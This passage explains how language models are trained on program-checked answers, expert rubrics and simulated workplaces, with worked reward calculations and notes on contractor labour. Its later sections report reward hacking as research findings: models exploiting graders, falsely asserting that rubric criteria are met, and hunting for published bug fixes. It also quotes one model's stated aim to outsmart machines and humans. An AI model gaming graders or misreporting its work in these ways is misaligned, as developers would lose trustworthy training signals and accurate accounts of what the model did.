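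The Manning edition of his textbook describes a continuing role for people at the frontier of what models can do and in establishing correct answers. It also gives a rule of thumb that human preference labels are noisy but have little bias, while machine labels are consistent but more biased. Collecting more labels averages out noise but doesn't remove a bias they all share, so 354,192 verdicts from one judge can contain less independent evidence than their number suggests.

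## Training on answers a program can check, 2024 to 2026

A program that checks a final answer against the correct one avoids the noise of human labels and the biases of a model used as a judge. It works only where a correct answer is known, as in most school and competition mathematics. Even in mathematics, OpenAI at first paid people to grade the reasoning as well as the final answer.

### Eight hundred thousand graded steps

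A program that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. To catch such solutions, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had labelers mark each step of solutions from a model based on GPT-4 as positive, negative or neutral. The training set has about 800,000 of these labels, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

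The researchers mostly showed labelers solutions that the current reward model scored highly even though the final answer was wrong. They estimated the benefit of this selection in a separate experiment, in which a large reward model replaced the labelers. Labeling the selected solutions was about 2.6 times as efficient as labeling random ones.

The finished reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. A ten-step solution with a probability of 0.95 at every step scores about 0.60. When the model picked the best of many solutions to each of 500 test problems, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of them. A reward model trained only on whether final answers were correct did worse, though it had about ten times as much training data. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the step-by-step model scored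 72.9%, the final-answer model scored 63.8%, and taking the most common answer scored 61.3%.

These results show that step labels help in choosing among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues did not use either reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the results do not settle which kind of feedback is better for reinforcement learning. An earlier study of grade-school mathematics had found little difference between the two kinds of feedback.

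Lightman and colleagues saw "no simple way to automate process supervision", their term for feedback on each step. *LeanPRM* (2026) recounts that other researchers soon found one. In Math-Shepherd, a method from later in 2023, a model completes the solution several times from a given step, and a program checks the final answers. If six of eight are right, the step looks promising. The method can produce any number of step labels from one answer key, but it needs a final answer to check, which an open-ended proof doesn't have.

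### From graded steps to graded results

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) introduced o1, a model trained by large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. The model ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming problems and would have placed among the top 500 US students in a qualifier for the national mathematics olympiad. OpenAI called the training process "highly data-efficient". In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe o1 as one of the first models trained on verifiable rewards at scale.

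The Chinese company DeepSeek described such training much more fully in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For a mathematics problem, a program compares the model's final answer with a reference answer and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, it runs the model's code on a set of tests. The model gets a second, equally weighted reward for putting its reasoning between the required markers, but neither reward depends on how it reached its answer.

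DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks, including those that grade individual steps, because it had seen models exploit them during long training runs. Stiennon and colleagues had found the same problem in summarization, where too much training against a reward model made the summaries worse. A program that compares numbers can also make mistakes, but it doesn't become less reliable as the model's writing gets stranger, so developers can train against it for much longer.

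### Eight attempts at one problem

Reinforcement learning requires estimating whether a reward is better or worse than expected. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, trains a second network to predict the reward. That network is usually about as large as the language model. Predicting the reward is especially hard during a long solution, because the language model may later correct what it has just written.

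Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in an earlier paper on mathematics, does without the second network. The model attempts each problem several times, and the algorithm compares the attempts with one another. If G attempts receive rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of r₁, …, r_G) / (standard deviation of r₁, …, r_G)

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. The squared distance from the mean is 0.5625 for each correct attempt and 0.0625 for each wrong one. These distances average 0.1875 over the eight attempts, so the standard deviation is √0.1875, or 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. Training makes every token of the two correct attempts more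 likely and every token of the six wrong ones less likely, in proportion to the advantages.

This calculation divides by the number of attempts when averaging, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Some programs divide by one less than that number, which would give +1.62 and −0.54.

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
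| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the grades. The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) explains.

Problems stop being useful as the model improves. A problem that the model solves in two of eight attempts today may be one it always solves after another month of training, and the developer then needs a harder one. A problem far beyond the model's ability is no use either. Answer keys don't go out of date as comparisons do, because a correct answer stays correct.

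The table also shows that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving rare outcomes the largest advantages, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out. A single success on a hard problem therefore counts for more than any one of four successes on a medium problem.

The full objective limits how far the model can move:

objective = average over attempts of [ min( ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) − β × KL divergence from a reference model ]

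Here ρ_i is the probability the model now gives to attempt i, divided by the probability it gave when it generated the attempt. The clip function keeps ρ_i between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so once a successful attempt has become 1 + ε times as likely, making it more likely doesn't increase the objective any further in that round. The last term penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model. DeepSeek kept this penalty weak, with a β of 0.001, and replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 steps, so the model could change a lot over a whole run.

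The choice of algorithm mainly affects how expensive training is. In DeepSeek's own comparison on a mathematics test, PPO at its usual settings did considerably worse than GRPO but came close after careful tuning.

### R1-Zero learns without demonstrations

DeepSeek first applied this method to DeepSeek-V3-Base without supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suspected that human examples would limit the model to human ways of reasoning and would often omit useful steps, such as checking one's work. To train the resulting model, R1-Zero, they used a short template with instructions to reason before answering, and provided no worked solutions to imitate.

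The model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. Both of the later scores are well above the average human contestant's. The model's answers also grew longer, it began to reconsider earlier steps, and its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. Some of the extra length may come from the training algorithm, GRPO. *OR Else* describes a bias in GRPO that can favour longer responses, which a later variant corrects.

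Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 attempts per problem, so the program graded about 5.3 million attempts. Human grading on this scale would have been impractical. At the $0.67 that Lee and colleagues assumed for judging a short summary, it would have cost about $3.6 million, and checking a long piece of mathematics takes far more time.

R1-Zero was a poor assistant. It mixed English and Chinese within a single piece of reasoning, and its output was hard to read. Its rewards depended only on the answer and the position of the markers, so an unreadable solution received the same reward as a clear one. On a standard test of checkable instructions, it followed every instruction in only 46.6% of prompts.

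R1-Zero's post-training used no demonstrations, but *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the base model had already read a great deal of mathematics and code, and that some web pages in its training text contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not add them deliberately. Liu and colleagues had found that this base model was the least likely of those they tested to answer a question given on its own, so it was not already behaving like an assistant. It may still have seen many examples of the reasoning that post-training later made common. R1-Zero is therefore strong evidence that a developer can train a base model to expert-level contest mathematics without buying solutions, but weaker evidence that the model discovered its methods by itself.

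### What R1 added back

To make a model that people would want to use, DeepSeek put R1 through four stages and reported scores after each.

| Model | Training | Where people or preference data entered | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on checkable problems | Problems, answers and tests | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| R1, after stage 1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of reasoning examples | People rewrote some examples and checked the machine-written ones | 59.0% | 50.1% |
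| R1, after stage 2 | Reinforcement learning on checkable problems, with a reward for keeping to one language | Problems, answers and tests | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| R1, after stage 3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | People checked some outputs; DeepSeek reused older fine-tuning data | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1, finished | Reinforcement learning with checks and reward models | 66,000 preference pairs and 106,000 safety examples | 79.8% | 87.6% |

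The examples for the first stage began as correct solutions from R1-Zero. Annotators rewrote some of them in a more natural, conversational style, and a language model rewrote many more using those as a pattern. People then checked the results. DeepSeek says it did this mainly for the product, because users prefer reasoning that reads like a person thinking in the first person. It also warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

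In the second stage, rewarding the model for keeping to one language slightly lowered its test results. DeepSeek kept the reward because people find the output easier to read, and so built a human preference into training through code, without using labels.

The third stage combined about 600,000 reasoning examples with 200,000 on writing, translation, factual questions and other tasks. The model from the previous stage wrote the reasoning examples, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. Where a program couldn't check an answer, DeepSeek-V3, the company's existing assistant, compared it with the reference answer. Some of the other 200,000 examples came from DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data. For some tasks, a model added reasoning before the answer, and human annotators checked the output for accuracy.

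DeepSeek used preference data last. It trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers, but a model, DeepSeek-V3, chose the better answer in each pair. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear difference. The questions came from public datasets and from users who had agreed to share their data. DeepSeek trained a separate reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers marked "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines. In its description of that dataset, DeepSeek doesn't say whether people or a model marked the answers.

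This final stage ran for 1,700 steps. DeepSeek used the rewards computed by a program throughout, but added the preference rewards only for the last 400 steps, because training on them for longer led the model to exploit them.

Judging by the table, these additions did little for mathematics. The finished R1 scores two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME but lower on a Chinese olympiad, at 78.8% against 88.1%. It gains 63 points on the AlpacaEval chat test and rises from 46.6% to 83.3% on the test of checkable instructions. The stages also added hundreds of thousands of machine-written examples, so the human annotators' share of the gain can't be determined from the scores. DeepSeek-V3 had been through its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and any human labels used there also influenced R1 through DeepSeek-V3's verdicts.

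### What people supply when a program grades

*DeepSeek-R1* concludes that reasoning depends less on large-scale human annotation than on hard questions, a reliable way to check answers, and enough computing power. The questions and the methods for checking answers still come largely from people.

| Subject | Problems | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 from exams and competitions | A match with the reference answer |
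| Programming | 17,000 competition problems and 8,000 bugs from real projects | Whether the code passes the tests |
| Science | 22,000 multiple-choice questions | The chosen option |
| Logic | 15,000 puzzles, some of them machine-made | The chosen option or number |

Lightman and colleagues collected about nine times as many labels as these 88,000 problems, but each of their labels applies to only one line of one solution, whereas a problem's answer key can be used to grade every attempt any model makes at it.

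Much of this material also falls outside the usual definition of human data. Examiners wrote the questions to test students, and programmers reported the bugs because they wanted them fixed. DeepSeek got this work the way developers get text for pre-training, so a count of labels bought for R1 would leave it out. The supply is limited because the problems must be neither too easy nor too hard for the current model. A developer that has used up the suitable public problems must pay someone to write more or have a model write them.

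Even the tests for programming problems involved both people and machines. DeepSeek gathered 7,655 problems from two competition sites that don't publish their tests, and had one of its models write programs to generate candidate tests. It relied on existing submissions to the problems, presumably written by human contestants, to check the candidates. It discarded tests that correct submissions failed and favoured tests that exposed faulty ones.

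People also choose the subjects, partly by how easily answers can be checked. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they were hard to check. It did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run, and R1 improved little over DeepSeek-V3 in that area. It had no reliable reward for tasks such as writing, so it relied on human annotation and a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. Subjects that are hard to check can become easier to check. *LeanPRM*, for example, uses Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step, to supervise a model that checks proofs written in ordinary prose.

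It is less certain how many problems a developer needs. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which training on a single human example almost matched training on thousands. If that result holds, the first few problems may mostly draw out what the model already learned in pre-training, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict. The number of problems would then be a poor guide to how much a model depends on them.

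### A model that sets its own problems

Zhao and colleagues tried to do without supplied problems as well. In their system, one language model proposes small programming tasks and then tries to solve them. Each task consists of a program, an input and an output, with one part missing. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs. Python runs the code to supply the correct answers and check the model's answers.

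The model also receives a reward for proposing useful tasks. If s is the share of attempts that solve a task, the reward is

reward for proposing = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise

The two zero cases are the ones with no differences between attempts for GRPO to use. Among the rest, harder tasks earn more. A task solved in one of eight attempts earns 0.875, and one solved in seven of eight earns 0.125. The researchers started the process with one example, a program that returns its input, and say that even this was unnecessary.

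This training raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model's average score from 56.6 to 61.6 on programming tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics tests, though the training included no mathematics problems. The trained model's overall average of 50.4 was the highest among models of that size in the comparison, 1.8 points above the best model trained on problems that people had collected.

That lead depends on the starting model. Self-made tasks helped much more than collected problems on the code-specialised Qwen, where the self-taught model averaged 50.4 and the three rivals trained on collected problems averaged 41.5 to 44.3. The best human problems helped slightly more on the other two base models. Starting from the general version of Qwen, the best rival, Open-Reasoner-Zero, averaged 48.6 after training on 57,000 collected problems, and the self-taught model averaged 46.8. On Meta's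 Llama 3.1 8B, human-collected mathematics problems raised the average from 16.0 to 20.5, and self-made tasks raised it to 19.2.

Training the model to propose tasks added little. When the researchers trained it only to solve tasks and prompted it for new ones, its average score fell by 1.4 points. Restricting it to one of the three types of task lowered the score by 3.5 points, which suggests that the researchers' design of the tasks contributed more than the model's skill in proposing them.

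The method also works only where a computer can produce the right answer. Zhao and colleagues restricted it to programs that always give the same output for the same input, and banned software packages that could damage the system. No comparable check exists for whether a letter to a grieving customer is tactful. Larger models gained more (5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion), so stronger models might do better than these results suggest. But the Llama version sometimes produced disturbing reasoning, including a stated aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers concluded that people still need to oversee the system, even though they don't need to write its tasks.

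### Open-weight models in 2026

By 2026, developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were using program-checked rewards well beyond mathematics. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a November report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. The team trained five expert versions of the largest model, one each for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions, which included knowing when not to answer. Each version acted in a simulated setting, sometimes with a machine playing the user, and a verifier scored the outcome. The team then merged the five versions into one model and fine-tuned it on demonstrations to fix remaining weaknesses.

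Small models tended to repeat themselves endlessly after this kind of training. The K2 team corrected this in two of them with preference pairs taken from the models' own looping output, so a defect that a program can presumably detect replaced a labeler's choice. The overview of the training process in *K2-Horizon* mentions no human labelers, but an overview can easily leave them out. The report also covers the collection of public data, which may include human work done for other projects. The team has released the code that produced its post-training data, so outsiders can trace where the examples came from.

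*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models that, like R1, learned easily checked tasks from rules and tests. For other tasks, DeepSeek stopped using reward models that output a single score, noting that they require extensive human annotation. Instead, the language model itself grades answers against rubrics, reasoning before it gives a grade. DeepSeek trains the model to judge by reinforcement learning, alongside its other skills, and says this approach works better and needs "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

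DeepSeek doesn't give the size of that set where it describes the method, and it doesn't say who wrote the rubrics. It also trained more than ten specialist models and distilled them into one, so a few annotations used for one specialist could affect the finished model without appearing in its last stage of training. The statement is good evidence that DeepSeek needs fewer human judgments per graded answer than it would with a conventional reward model. It doesn't show how much human work was needed in total, because one person's rubric, like an answer key, can be used to grade any number of attempts.

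## Experts who write tasks and grading criteria, 2025 to 2026

In 2025, AI companies began paying large numbers of professionals to write tasks and rubrics, so that a model could grade every attempt at a task without further expert input.

*You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026) describes a project that Katya (a pseudonym), a former content marketer, worked on for Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data. Hundreds of people on her project each wrote a request that someone might send to a chatbot, then an ideal answer, then a detailed checklist of what made the answer ideal. A task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it.

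People who write rubrics told Dzieza and Field, for The Verge's *Feeding the machine* (2025), that they often spend ten hours or more refining one. People in the data industry said developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics per training run. At ten hours each, 50,000 rubrics would take about 250 people a year of full-time work, whereas about 40 contractors supplied the labels for InstructGPT. The rubric figures are informal and come from an industry that benefits from the impression of high demand.

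### From a medical question to a training update

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI, which sells human data, published a method for training on rubrics, along with the data, in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (a unit of chemical quantity), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first because correcting the acidity too fast can cause harm.

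GPT-4o wrote this rubric from the reference answer, whereas on a project like Katya's a specialist would write the question, the answer and the rubric. Each of the seven criteria is labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively. The table applies the weighted criteria to four invented answers.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
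|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Explains why the first dose should be only partial | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values correctly | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
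| Interprets the base deficit as a sign of severe acidosis | 0.3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Avoids giving the full amount without a warning | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Score** | | **1.00** | **0.94** | **0.49** | **0.32** |

Answer C gives the right dose with no explanation. Answer D does the arithmetic and recommends all 780 mEq.

A second language model acts as the grader. It reads the question, an answer and a criterion, and returns c = 1 if the answer meets the criterion and c = 0 if not. The score is

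score = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

where w_j is the weight of criterion j. The weights add up to 5.3, and answer D meets criteria worth 1.7, so it scores 1.7 / 5.3, or 0.32. A mathematics problem with an answer key is the special case of a rubric with one criterion.

GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, then compares each score with the average of the four. The resulting advantages are +1.07 for A, +0.88 for B, −0.68 for C and −1.27 for D, so training makes A and B more likely and C and D less likely. A program that checked only for the number 150 would have given A, B and C the same score.

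Gunjal and colleagues had the model write 16 answers to each question. *Autorubric* (2026) reports an experiment that trained a small model on about 320 prompts, with an average of 7.4 expert-curated criteria per prompt. The model wrote eight answers per prompt in each of five passes, so each rubric was used to grade 40 answers. Grading all of the roughly 12,800 answers cost about $12, or a tenth of a cent each. The average score on separate prompts rose only from 0.756 to 0.795. Even this small gain probably overstates the improvement, because the experiment reports the best of ten versions, chosen on those same prompts.

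### HealthBench and its physicians

HealthBench, the best-known collection of expert criteria, began as a test. OpenAI released it in 2025 with 5,000 conversations about health and about 48,000 criteria written by physicians, or roughly ten per conversation. A model grades answers against these criteria. In an example from *Feeding the machine*, a user asks about an unresponsive neighbour, and the answer earns credit for advice to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, along with 16 other criteria.

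The value of the physicians' work then depends on whether the model applies their criteria as a physician would. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, with human graders in medicine and science. The models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that weights "met" and "not met" verdicts equally and reaches 100 when all verdicts match. Mahmoud and colleagues say this is within the range of agreement between human graders on HealthBench. This is good evidence for using the strongest models as graders, but developers often train with cheaper ones, which do worse.

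Gunjal and colleagues also used the physicians' criteria for training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in several ways on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| A grade from 1 to 10, with no guidance for the grader | 23.9% |
| A grade from 1 to 10, with a reference answer for comparison | 31.7% |
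| Rubrics that a model wrote without seeing a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

In the rubric rows, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall grade. This worked better than the weighted sum in most of the team's tests. The exact weights may not matter much, because removing the importance labels in another experiment raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%.

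The expert answers helped far more when used to write rubrics than when used as examples to imitate. Physicians' rubrics did no better than rubrics a model derived from a reference answer, so one good answer from an expert may have been enough for this small model. Rubrics a model wrote without the reference answer led to a score about four points lower. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as whether the answer is concise, also did worse than rubrics written for each question.

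GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded both the training answers and the final test, so some of the improvement in this comparison may come from learning what GPT-4o-mini rewards. The team's broader experiments provide a partial check. Training on rubrics beat unguided grading by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions where the result doesn't depend on a grader's judgment.

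Other evidence suggests that model-written rubrics leave out details. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared them with human rubrics from HealthBench and found that they captured some of the general intent but missed fine-grained, clinically grounded criteria. Models wrote better rubrics when they were shown rubrics for similar questions. Perhaps a 7-billion-parameter model has so much to learn that the missing details hardly affect its score. If so, they would matter more for a stronger model.

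Developers were still buying mostly human-written rubrics in January 2026, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a report by Kourabi and Patel (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis. They expect model-written rubrics to improve. *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) describes another method, in which a model learns to write criteria that separate published expert writing from its own current output. The model then trains on those criteria, and the process repeats until they no longer distinguish its writing from the experts'. This method needs no new work from experts, but it needs a body of excellent writing, such as the prize-winning fiction used in one of the experiments.

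### How models exploit graders

Mahmoud and colleagues, some of whom had worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested how far a model can raise its score without improving. They trained the same small Qwen model with two different graders, GPT-4o-mini and the much more expensive to run GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel of three leading models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of each.

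Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at criteria for which the model had just begun to receive credit and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

With the weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, the share of newly credited criteria that the panel judged unmet rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't climb. On HealthBench, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

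The panel's rejections fell into three groups. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the grader accepted some of them. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer only implied. In 29%, the answer mentioned a related idea or the general topic but didn't make the required point. The stronger grader made about one-seventh as many of these errors, in nearly the same proportions.

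The bicarbonate question shows how a small error of this kind affects training. One criterion requires the answer to show the calculation and then note the lower dose. Suppose the grader gives answer D credit for the calculation alone. D's score rises from 0.32 to 0.45, and its advantage rises from −1.27 to −1.07. The advantage of C, the terse but safe answer, falls from −0.68 to −0.92, so training discourages C's safe dose almost as strongly as D's dangerous one.

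*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a cruder exploit, in which a model trained on rubrics increasingly asserted that its answer met the requirements, even when the derivation or explanation was missing. At one late stage, all eight answers received full marks for 41% of prompts. When the rubric scores are all equal, they give GRPO nothing to learn from, although some of the answers may be better than others. The researchers regraded the suspicious answers with a grader that had to quote supporting text before giving credit.

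Checking for exploitation usually requires a second, better grader. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for instance, scores answers with both every 20 steps and tracks the share of criteria on which the training grader is too generous. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric:

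gap = average per token of [ log π(answer | question) − log π(answer | question, rubric) ]

The gap is normally negative and approaches zero as the model learns to answer as it would if it could see the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of them. A developer could stop training when the gap peaks, even though the training grader's scores are still rising.

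A better grader can't make up for something important that a rubric leaves out. Even when GPT-OSS-120B was the grader in training, judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained model, while judges who assessed overall quality without them preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most of the gains came on criteria that check whether an answer contains something, so adding claims usually raised the score. A rubric writer can deduct points for likely errors, but has to predict them. Gunjal and colleagues found that the pitfall criteria their model wrote made no difference to the results, and they suggest that writing good ones often requires human intuition and expertise.

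### Simulated workplaces

Questions with written answers cover only part of professional work. Models can practise other tasks, such as filing an expense report or fixing a program, in reinforcement learning (RL) environments, which are simulated settings with tools, data and a grader. In one, a model might search a copy of Airbnb's website for the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates. In another, it might use a spreadsheet program to build a table of revenue by region from raw sales data, and the grader would compare the table with a reference solution.

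In January 2026, Barber and Denain gathered views on this trade for the research organisation Epoch AI from 18 people at environment companies and AI developers, nine in conversation and nine in writing. The table uses their figures, except for the price of a website copy, which comes from Kourabi and Patel.

| What the developer buys | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
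| A copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

Most contracts are worth six or seven figures per quarter. These are recollections from a small group of interviewees, some of whom sell environments, but several independently gave the same range for tasks.

The tasks for a website copy can cost more than the copy itself. One copy may support hundreds of tasks, and 200 tasks at $200 to $2,000 each would cost $40,000 to $400,000, compared with $20,000 for the copy. OpenAI has bought hundreds of such copies, according to Kourabi and Patel, and developers can reuse them for later models. A company that sells a task without exclusivity can also supply it to several developers, so one expert's work may help train competing models.

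Interviewees most often named resistance to exploitation as the mark of a good environment. A model asked to fix a bug may search for the published solution or look for the fix in later versions of the project. One founder said that a grader needs many rounds of revision before it can withstand such tricks.

Interviewees also cared about a task's difficulty, and several wanted the model to solve it at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. If the model never does, the task may be impossible, and one way to check is to have a second expert try it without seeing the answer. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time.

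Several interviewees said that finding experts is easier than supervising them. A researcher at a newer AI company wondered how to tell whether contractors were writing the tasks themselves or having a language model do it. Another complained that some website copies were so buggy that training on them was useless.

Model developers can avoid much of this work for programming tasks by reusing what programmers have already done. Kourabi and Patel describe a public pipeline, SWE-rebench, that started with 450,000 proposed changes to software projects and automatically turned 21,336 of them into tasks, with the projects' own tests as graders. Dzieza reports that office work leaves no comparable public record, so Mercor pays consultants, bankers and lawyers to play out a project at an invented firm. One team writes a hundred or more emails, forecasts and slide decks, sometimes over several 16-hour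 days. A second team then uses this material to write tasks that a model fails, along with rubrics and ideal answers.

### How much to spend on a task

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that developers should pay thousands of dollars for each task. The three wrote for Mechanize, a company that sells such tasks and ended the article with a recruitment notice. Their case rests on an estimate of the computing that each task uses:

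500,000 tokens per attempt × $15 per million tokens = $7.50
$7.50 × 64 attempts = $480 per training run
$480 × 5 uses of the task = $2,400

A developer who spends $2,400 of computing on a task, they argue, would be foolish to save money by buying a bad one.

None of the four inputs is a direct measurement of a leading developer's training. The $15 is the price xAI charged customers for output from its Grok 4 model in August 2025. Erdil and colleagues use it because a developer could sell the same computing to customers, but the cost of running the model is presumably lower. Attempts at the time averaged about 100,000 tokens, which would give $480 over a task's life, but Erdil and colleagues expected attempts to become five times as long within a year. Their figure of five uses is a cautious guess. They attribute the 64 attempts to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek reports 16 per problem for R1-Zero,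 which would reduce the total to $600. Some of Epoch's interviewees spoke of 64 or 128 attempts, and 128 would double the original total to $4,800.

The argument holds even if these numbers are well off. If computing costs $2,400 per task, training on a $200 task costs $2,600 and training on a $2,000 task costs $4,400. The second task is ten times the price, but it is worth buying if the model learns 1.7 times as much from it. If computing costs $600, the model has to learn about 3.3 times as much. Erdil and colleagues offer no experiment to test whether models do learn more from a $2,000 task. Mechanize had predicted that prices would reach a few thousand dollars within a year, but most of the prices that Barber and Denain collected five months later were lower.

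### Specialists on short contracts

Scale AI built its early business on large numbers of general workers, who drew boxes around stop signs in photographs and later rated chatbot answers. In early 2024, it asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers. By March 2026, Mercor was reporting about 30,000 professionals working on its platform each week, and data companies were advertising for lawyers, chefs, police sergeants and experts in teenage humour. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and people who do the work alongside full-time jobs.

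Specialists mostly added to the general workforce rather than replacing it. Developers kept buying the older kinds of data, according to *Feeding the machine*. Business Insider reports in *Inside the unseen operation to turbocharge Claude Code* that about 1,000 software engineers working through the data company Snorkel AI were giving feedback on answers from Anthropic's coding tool. Two of them said they earned $280 per task.

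Pay varies widely. In October 2026, recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). A contractor quoted in Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) called the pay excellent. Dzieza met a playwright who made $10,000 a month and people who tagged Instagram videos for $21 an hour. Hourly rates are a poor guide to income because the work may stop at any time. Katya's first project paused two days after she started, and Mercor cancelled it a few days later.

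The largest reported cancellation came in November 2025. Mercor ended a project for Meta that more than 5,000 people had worked on, then offered them a new one at $16 an hour, Business Insider reported in *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*. Workers told Dzieza that the new job was exactly the same. Mercor called Business Insider's information inaccurate but wouldn't say what was wrong. A spokesperson told Dzieza that project work can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job.

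Some of the instability comes from how developers train models. A developer finds its model weak in chemistry and orders a batch of tasks. The chemists then wait while the developer trains the model on the batch and measures the effect. The developer may next want harder tasks, only organic chemistry, or nothing. One worker with a master's degree in linguistics had written three or four rubrics a week for a year. In late 2025 he could barely produce one, because the project accepted only questions that the model got wrong and he was running out of them. His project ended, and five months later he had not found another.

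Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers, who may have had more to complain about than those who didn't talk to him. Still, nearly all who had worked for Mercor said that requirements grew while the time allowed and the pay shrank. Mercor tracks contractors with software that records what they do on their computers and can deduct time it classes as unproductive. Some said they switched the software off and worked unpaid to meet their targets. Three class-action lawsuits filed in the six months before Dzieza's article accuse Mercor of treating people as independent contractors while controlling them like employees.

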